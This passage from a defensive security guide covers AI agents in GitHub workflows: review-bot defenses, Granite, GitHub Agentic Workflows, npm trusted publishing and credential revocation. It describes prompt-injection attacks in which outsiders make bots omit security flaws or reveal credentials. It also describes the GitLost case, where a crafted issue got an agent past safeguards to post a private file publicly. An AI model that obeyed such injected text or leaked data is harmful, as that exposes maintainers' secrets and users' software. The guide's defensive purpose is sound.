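| The first three and the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 | Nothing in this test |

The setting "persist-credentials: false", the only defense that involved no trade-off, stops the standard action for fetching code from leaving the job token in Git's configuration. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the action, whether or not an AI agent is present. The setting did not protect Gemini's API key, which the agent's software kept in the memory of a different process.

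Restricting the bot's tools blocked all the credential thefts in the test, because each one required a shell. It also prevented the bot from completing one ordinary task that needed a shell. The manipulated reviews continued, because a bot doesn't need a tool to leave a security flaw out of its review.

Removing Markdown files blocked the attacks in configuration files such as CLAUDE.md. But agents are starting to accept instructions in other formats. Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Claude Code Action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test attacks through these files, but a filter that covers only Markdown would not stop them. A maintainer who blocks files by name has to update the blocklist whenever the provider adds a format.

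The author filter stopped every attack by refusing to review pull requests from people outside a trusted list. A project that gets most of its changes from outsiders would lose most of its reason to have the bot, and the score of four tasks out of five doesn't reflect that loss. The count of zero successful attacks also depends on which attacks were tested, and all of them came from outsiders. A malicious configuration file that a maintainer had merged before adding the filter would still work.

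Advisory-only permissions come closest to separating reading from writing, because the bot can comment but can't merge by itself. Under these permissions, all nine attacks still succeeded by their original definitions, since the reviews left out the security flaw and the agent could reveal credentials. Taking away a bot's power to merge protects the code only if the person who merges doesn't rely on the bot's review.

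Isbarov and colleagues recommend using the first three defenses together for fully automated review of outside contributions. I think that is reasonable for a review bot, but the results don't transfer to issue bots. The researchers left their two issue-based attacks out of this experiment because these defenses act only on the pull request path. For the issue bot that revealed private repositories in their tests, they recommend letting only the project's members or owners start it.

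### Limiting each step

Some jobs are hard to split because their steps work on the same files. Moazen and colleagues built *Granite*, which instead limits what each step of a job can do with the job token.

Granite gives each step a substitute for the real token that only identifies the step. When the step sends a request to GitHub, a separate controller checks the request against the step's policy and supplies the real token only if the request complies.

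The policy depends on the event as well as the action. For example, tj-actions/changed-files needs permission to read pull requests when a pull request starts the workflow, but needs none when somebody pushes code, because it can use Git alone. A fixed policy for the action would grant the permission in both cases.

The researchers reproduced ten kinds of attack on 42 jobs with excess permissions, and Granite prevented them. It removed write access from about 83.3% of the steps that held it. That share would probably be lower across all jobs, because these were chosen for their excess permissions. Steps took 7.9% longer on average, ranging from 1.9% for Docker actions to 8.5% for JavaScript actions. In compatibility tests on 46 repositories, every job that worked on an ordinary runner behaved the same under Granite, except one that Granite blocked by design.

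The workflows need no changes, but the project has to supply its own runners, because GitHub doesn't let outsiders modify its hosted ones. Moazen and colleagues also advise developers to review the policies before enforcing them.

Granite alone would not have blocked the attack path at Cline. It controls only the job token, not stored secrets, personal access tokens or identity tokens, and the triage bot's job token already had limited permissions. With Granite in place, the agent could still have run a stranger's program, which could have altered the cache, and the nightly workflows would still have held their publishing credentials.

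The two-job design would have blocked the attack at its first step, provided that the model had no tools. If the maintainers had moved the same agent into a reading job but let it keep its shell, a stranger could still have poisoned the cache from there. The reading job must therefore have no write permissions and no way to pass on anything except its answer.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows gives maintainers a ready-made version of this separation. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview in June, and it became available to every repository on github.com on October 28, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026). The tool's designers assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and to abuse the channels it may legitimately use (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026).

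GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. A compiler produces the workflow file. In strict mode, it rejects write permissions.
2. When an event starts the workflow, a first stage checks the role and permissions of the person who caused it. Another cleans up the text, for example by removing control characters and links to untrusted sites.
3. The agent runs in a container (an isolated environment on the runner) with read-only permissions. A firewall restricts which sites it can contact.
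4. The agent's requests for changes go into a file instead of directly to GitHub.
5. A separate job asks a model to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations in that file. If the model finds any, the run stops.
6. Other jobs carry out the remaining requests, each with the permissions for one kind of change. The job that adds labels can write to issues, for instance, and only the one that opens pull requests can write to the code.

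For example, a bot in a repository published by Apache sorts issues on weekdays and explains its choice of label in a comment, although its stated permissions only let it read issues.

The design also keeps the model's key away from the agent. The agent sends its requests to a proxy in another container, and the proxy adds the key. This should prevent the kind of theft that Microsoft demonstrated with Claude Code's file reader, because the agent's process no longer contains the key. However, GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in the agent's container. A program that a stranger planted there could presumably still use the model at the project's expense.

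An assessor should rely on some stages more than others. A maintainer can limit an agent to three pull requests per run, and ordinary code enforces the limit whatever the model does. The detection stage is weaker, because it normally uses the same kind of model as the agent and reads output that a stranger may have influenced. It may catch many attacks, but it cannot be relied on to stop all of them.

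GitHub also says that the staging doesn't protect against wrongly assigned permissions, a limitation that mattered within a month of the public preview.

### GitLost

On July 6, 2026, the security company Noma published an attack that used an agent with no permission to change code. Levi's *GitLost* describes a GitHub Agentic Workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied in a public comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones.

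The researchers opened an issue in a public repository that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Among other questions, they asked for the contents of a file in a private repository belonging to the organization. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched the file and posted its contents in a public comment.

GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by trying different wordings. They used their own repositories and a harmless README file, and Levi reports no theft from a real organization. An attacker would have needed only a GitHub account and an organization with a similarly configured bot.

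The jobs were properly separated here. The agent only read, and another job posted a comment of a kind the maintainer had allowed. The problem was the combination of what the agent could read and who could see its answer. A job token covers only its own repository, so somebody must have given the workflow another credential with wider access.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, whereas under GitHub's documentation the wide read access would be a configuration error. Both views have some merit. No filter can reliably distinguish a private paragraph from a public one, so the maintainer has to limit the access. But a platform has a record of which repositories are private, and it could by default block an agent from reading them and posting publicly in the same run. GitHub had announced in March that it would add controls based on visibility and on the role of an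 item's author "in the coming months".

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub knew that Noma planned to publish but did not reply to questions from The Register. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when the article appeared. A later guide from the software vendor Aident, *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, reports that GitHub's documentation treats token scope as a security boundary, which again leaves the choice of scope to the maintainer.

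### Read access can be critical

A bot that can read private code and post public comments has a critical impact rating, even if it can't change the code, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

A maintainer can test for this without predicting the model's behavior. Let R be the repositories that the agent can read, A(r) the people allowed to read repository r, and P the people who can see the agent's output. The arrangement is safe from this kind of leak if

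P ⊆ A(r) for every r in R.

In GitLost, P was everybody and R included a private repository, so the condition failed before anyone wrote a malicious issue. The same test applies to secrets and internal documents that an agent can open, and to every place where its output may appear, including public logs.

The simplest fix is to make R smaller by giving the agent access only to the repository it serves. If the bot needs private background, the maintainer can instead make P smaller by sending the answer to a private channel, where an employee decides what to publish. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports similar advice from Noma to minimize permissions and limit what agents may disclose publicly. It also quotes Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive, who considers anything in a private repository that an agent can read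 "one well-crafted issue away from public".

Some bots need both private material and a public output. A company might want its labeling bot to consult an internal list of known faults before it sorts a customer's report. Such a bot fails the condition, but restricting it to a fixed list of labels limits what it can leak. A stranger could perhaps learn from a label whether the company already knew about a fault, but would have to file many reports to learn much more. If the bot could also write free-text replies, it could reveal the whole list at once.

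## Protecting and withdrawing publishing credentials

Splitting a bot into two jobs limits what a stranger can do through that one bot. A maintainer can also protect the publishing credentials, which reduces the risk from every bot in the repository, including those nobody has assessed yet.

### Keeping the release job apart

If a project publishes a command-line tool on npm from the same repository as its summary bot, the release job should use a fresh runner, no shared cache and no files from jobs outside the release workflow. npm's guide to publishing from a workflow, *trusted publishers*, contains a sample file that turns caching off, with the comment "never use caching in release builds". Without a cache, the build has to download every library again, but most projects release far less often than they test.

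Some actions use the cache without being configured to, so it's safer to block cache access altogether. GitHub Actions now supports this through its cache-mode setting, according to *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026).

Even a release job with clean inputs runs a lot of outside code, such as the install scripts of libraries. To keep the publishing credential away from that code, the workflow can build the package in one job and upload it in a second job that does nothing else. Only the second job has the credential. An altered library could still put malicious code into the package, but it couldn't copy the credential and use it later.

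The Eclipse Foundation, which runs the Open VSX registry, describes a service that automatically built and published popular extensions from a list. The service once ran the extensions' build scripts without proper isolation, so the author of one listed extension could have obtained a token for publishing new versions of any other extension under its publisher's name.

### Test releases and limited credentials

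Test releases need their own package name and, on the extension marketplaces, their own publisher account. Otherwise a credential for nightly test releases can also publish production releases, as it could at Cline. The drawback is that testers have to install a differently named product.

If the nightly build has a separate package name, the maintainer can give the nightly workflow a token that works only for that package. npm has offered such tokens since March 2023. According to GitHub's *General availability of granular access token on npm* (2023), a maintainer can also set an expiry date and limit the network addresses from which a token can be used.

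Separate settings for the same package don't give this protection. Since September 2026, an npm package can have several publishing configurations, each naming a repository, a workflow and optionally an environment. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that npm accepts a release if it matches any one of them. If Cᵢ is the set of workflow runs that configuration i allows to publish, the runs that can publish the package are

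C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₖ.

Adding a strict configuration never makes this set smaller. Carefully protecting the production workflow doesn't help if the nightly workflow can publish directly to the same package, because none of the criteria covers the version number.

### Approval before publishing

npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, puts a person between the workflow and the users. The workflow uploads a version to a holding area, npm scans it for malware, and a maintainer then approves or rejects it using two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity. The workflow can't approve its own upload, because npm doesn't accept workflow credentials for that step.

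A project can also require approval on GitHub before the release job starts. This can stop an unwanted run, but the reviewer hasn't seen the finished package, and someone with a stolen npm token can publish without approval, as happened at Cline. Requiring approval at the registry protects against both unwanted runs and stolen tokens if the package can't be published any other way.

Approval rules on GitHub need a separate check. Houwing recalls that workflows could originally approve pull requests, and that these approvals satisfied rules requiring review. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left workflow approvals allowed by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break.

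The OpenJS Foundation's *publishing securely on npm* recommends publishing by hand for security-critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers, but notes that this can slow down larger teams. Staged publishing is a reasonable compromise for those teams, since the pipeline prepares the release and a person decides whether to publish it. That person still has to check what is in the package, because approving every version within seconds adds little protection.

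### Trusted publishing step by step

Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing credential. PyPI introduced it in April 2023, and RubyGems, npm and crates.io (the registry for the Rust language) have followed, according to *two factor authentication across package registries* (2026). It uses the OIDC identity tokens that also let workflows log in to cloud providers:

1. The maintainer tells the registry which workflow may publish the package, by giving the repository's owner, its name and the workflow's file name. An environment name is optional.
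2. Somebody starts a release. A job with the permission "id-token: write" asks GitHub for an identity token.
3. GitHub issues a signed token that states which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
4. The job sends the token to the registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's statements with the maintainer's settings.
5. If they match, the registry accepts the job as a publisher. PyPI does this by returning an upload token that works for 15 minutes.
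6. The job uploads the package. For a public package from a public repository on GitHub, npm also publishes a provenance attestation.

If a project uses trusted publishing and has removed its old tokens, an attacker who steals all the repository's secrets won't find a publishing credential among them. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized", but according to npm's current guide, npm also accepts tokens and manual releases. To block tokens, the maintainer has to choose the setting that disallows them, and should then revoke any that remain.

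A release job may still need a credential to install private libraries. npm recommends a read-only token for this, so that code which steals it can't publish anything.

### Code inside the approved workflow

The registry checks which workflow is requesting access but doesn't check whether the code running in it is malicious. If an outsider's code runs in the approved job, it can request an identity token and publish just as the maintainer's own code can. PyPI's *Security model* therefore tells maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". In guidance for registries, Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation writes that trusted publishers are "not a panacea".

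npm's guide claims that the short-lived tokens can't be extracted. PyPI's documentation is more cautious: PyPI explains that its upload token behaves exactly like an ordinary one apart from the 15-minute limit. That is plenty of time for a program already running in the job. The token may also cover more than one package, because PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that it works for every project that trusts the same workflow.

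npm's sample file installs libraries, builds, tests and publishes in a single job, so an altered test library could request the identity token too. A maintainer can avoid this by giving "id-token: write" only to the separate upload job.

Matching on a file name leaves another gap, because someone who can write to any branch can add a workflow there with the same name as the approved one, and the registry may accept it. *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes attackers who did this on a throwaway branch. Naming an environment in the registry's settings and letting only the main branch use that environment on GitHub closes this gap. PyPI strongly recommends naming an environment, although neither registry requires it.

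npm used to identify a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID, so an attacker who claimed a name its owner had given up could gain that repository's permission to publish packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on October 2, 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

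A new npm publishing configuration now expires unless it completes a release within two days. That release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent ID. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) describes the deadline as a limit on hijacking through reclaimed names.

Projects that run Granite on their own machines have to run the release job on a hosted runner without Granite, because npm doesn't yet accept trusted publishing from a project's own runners.

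### Current token rules

npm changed its rules for stored tokens several times in 2025 and 2026. The table combines GitHub's announcements, from GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) to GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026).

| Date | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2025 | New tokens with write access expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most |
| November 5, 2025 | npm stops issuing "classic" tokens, the older type; new write tokens require 2FA unless the maintainer chooses to bypass it |
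| December 9, 2025 | Classic tokens stop working |
| February 3, 2026 | Older write tokens with longer lifetimes expire |
| July 31, 2026 | Tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer create tokens or change maintainers, package access or trusted publishers |
| September 18, 2026 | Maintainers can create tokens that stage a version but can't publish it |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that bypass 2FA can no longer publish directly |

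A project that still stores an npm write token therefore has to replace it about four times a year. Stage-only tokens are safer than their predecessors, but they still allow their holder to deprecate versions and move dist-tags, the labels such as "latest" that decide which version users get by default. An attacker with such a token could perhaps direct users to an old version with a known flaw.

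The Visual Studio Code Marketplace has relied on personal access tokens from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's development service. A global token works in every organization its owner can access. Microsoft's *Retirement of Global Personal Access Tokens in Azure DevOps* (2025) sets December 1, 2026 as the last day for global tokens and recommends short-lived logins through Entra, the company's identity service. According to a task in MongoDB's public tracker, the company, which publishes an extension, had to change its login method before December or its releases would stop.

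Open VSX issues personal access tokens too. In October 2025, its operators revoked a small number that developers had accidentally exposed in public repositories (The Hacker News, 2025). Attackers had used some of them to distribute manipulated extensions, according to heise online's *Open VSX*. The registry has since introduced a recognizable token prefix, and in January 2026 it announced pre-publication checks that would look for exposed secrets and hold back suspicious uploads (Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* gives the full list).

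### Withdrawing an exposed credential

A credential can still work after its owner thinks it has been revoked, as Cline found when it revoked the wrong npm token. The procedure below includes a test for that mistake.

1. List every copy of the credential and everything the credential could have created.
2. Revoke it at the service that issued it.
3. Test that the old credential fails.
4. Compare the published versions with the source.
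5. Tell users what happened and what they should do.

The list should cover secrets in the repository, its environments and the organization, as well as other pipelines and developers' computers. Maintainers should also check the token page of every account that can publish, since a token may appear only there. On Open VSX, for example, GitGuardian's *Open VSX Access Token* tells users to sign in with the account that owns the token.

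Revoking a leaked token may not be enough if an attacker has already used it to obtain others. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a leaked token that bypassed two-factor authentication (2FA) could previously create new tokens or add a maintainer. If such a token leaked before the restriction, the project should review its maintainers, tokens and trusted publishers. Trusted publishing leaves no stored token to revoke, so a project withdraws it by deleting the trusted publisher configuration.

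If an unauthorized person may have the credential, the maintainer should revoke it immediately, even if that breaks the next release. Its replacement can wait until the project has fixed the leak, because the new credential may otherwise leak the same way.

To test the revocation, the maintainer sends a harmless request that needs the credential, such as reading a private package, before and after revoking it. The request should succeed the first time and fail the second. If it fails both times, the test doesn't show that the revocation worked, because the credential may never have had that permission. GitHub doesn't display a secret's value after it is saved, so the stored copy may be the only one available. It's best to delete that copy only after the test, and to run the test from a small new workflow rather than the one that leaked the credential.

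The maintainer should check every version published since the credential was first exposed, which may have been long before anybody reported the problem. For each version, the maintainer looks for a matching commit and release run, then rebuilds the package and compares its contents with the published copy. Rebuilding can produce harmless differences, such as dates, that somebody has to examine by hand.

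Two records make this quicker. npm shows maintainers whether each version was staged, approved or rejected. Provenance attestations let software automatically spot a release with an unfamiliar publisher or no attestation, as PyPI's *Security model* notes. Neither record rules out a poisoned cache, so somebody still has to inspect the release's contents. The maintainer should also check the dist-tags and reject any staged version that nobody recognizes.

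Users need to know the affected version numbers, the dates, what the added code did and how to remove it. If that code could read credentials on their computers, they also have to replace those credentials, and the project should tell them so even if it can't prove that any were stolen.

### When to assess a bot again

An assessment goes out of date when a bot's authority changes, so a project should repeat the relevant part after each change instead of waiting for an annual review.

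| Event | Sign that authority has grown | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool for an agent | The tool list now includes shell commands, file editing or network access | Inventory and trace |
| A new trigger | Outsiders can cause the new event, or a setting now lets anyone start the bot | Questions about who can steer it |
| A new secret | A workflow mentions another secret, or an organization shares an existing one with more repositories | Inventory and trace |
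| A new or updated template | The change history shows a new write permission or a deleted permissions block | Whole assessment |
| A new shared cache | A release job starts to reuse saved files, or a bot gains write access to the cache | Trace |
| A new bot account | The account can write to several repositories or appears among a package's maintainers | Trace from every repository it can write to |
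| A changed publishing setting | A configuration that could only stage versions can now publish directly or move dist-tags | Risk rating |

Many of these signs appear in the history of the workflow files, so a project can catch them by requiring a second person to review changes to those files. Organization secrets, app permissions and registry settings are stored elsewhere, so somebody has to check them separately. If a project still uses npm tokens, the renewal every 90 days is a convenient time to do this.

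An outside action can change without leaving a trace in the project's history, as happened with changed-files. In October 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced lockfiles for workflows, which record the exact saved version of each action. Later runs use that version even if the action's owner moves a tag. According to GitHub (2026), the lockfile also covers the actions that each action depends on, and updates appear as changes that a maintainer can review. That would have made the altered reviewdog action much harder to introduce into another project unnoticed. A lockfile doesn't show whether the recorded version is safe, so somebody still has to review that version first.

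### Who should answer for the setup

Tool makers can prevent the same mistake in thousands of projects with one change, which is the main argument for making them responsible for safe defaults. Few actions that accept prompts let maintainers control who may call them, so many maintainers would have to write that protection themselves. The users who install a bad release also have no say in how the project configures its bots.

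Some makers already follow this approach. npm turned off the new permission to move dist-tags for every configuration, old and new (GitHub, *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing*, 2026). Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks for other software, goes further. It refuses all deployments from the pull_request_target trigger, and a project can't override this (Arderne, *Trusted publishing for GitHub Actions*, 2026).

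The case for leaving configuration to each project is that tool makers don't know what each project needs. A registry's operators can't tell how many maintainers a team has, or whether its nightly release needs to publish without approval. So PyPI makes maintainers responsible for securing the workflows they register.

Strict defaults can also break working software. *npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) describes how npm's move away from its old tokens disrupted maintainers' work. npm revoked the tokens three weeks after the planned date of November 19, 2025. GitHub also postponed its block on pull_request_target. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) gave November 2 as the starting date, but GitHub later announced December 2.

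To avoid such disruption, makers often apply a safer default only to new projects. Trusted publishing configurations that maintainers create on npm today can only stage versions by default, but those created before May 20, 2026 can still publish directly. Houwing notes that many of GitHub's new protections are likewise optional for existing organizations. The oldest projects, which may have the most users, therefore get the least protection. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) ("GitHub rolls out its arsenal to limit 'pwn request' attacks") similarly argues that GitHub's strategy will work only if the whole ecosystem agrees to use the tools.

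The stronger case is for safe defaults that a project can override only through an explicit setting, preferably one recorded in its change history. Maintainers with unusual needs can still meet them, and reviewers can see that someone chose to override the default. For old projects, the maker can announce a date for the change, as npm did, and accept some complaints. Makers should also take responsibility for flaws that no project could have avoided through its settings, such as npm's reliance on repository names.

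The project remains responsible for every setting it loosens and every credential it adds. One named maintainer should keep the list of publishing credentials and read security reports, and a second should be able to revoke all the credentials when the first is away.
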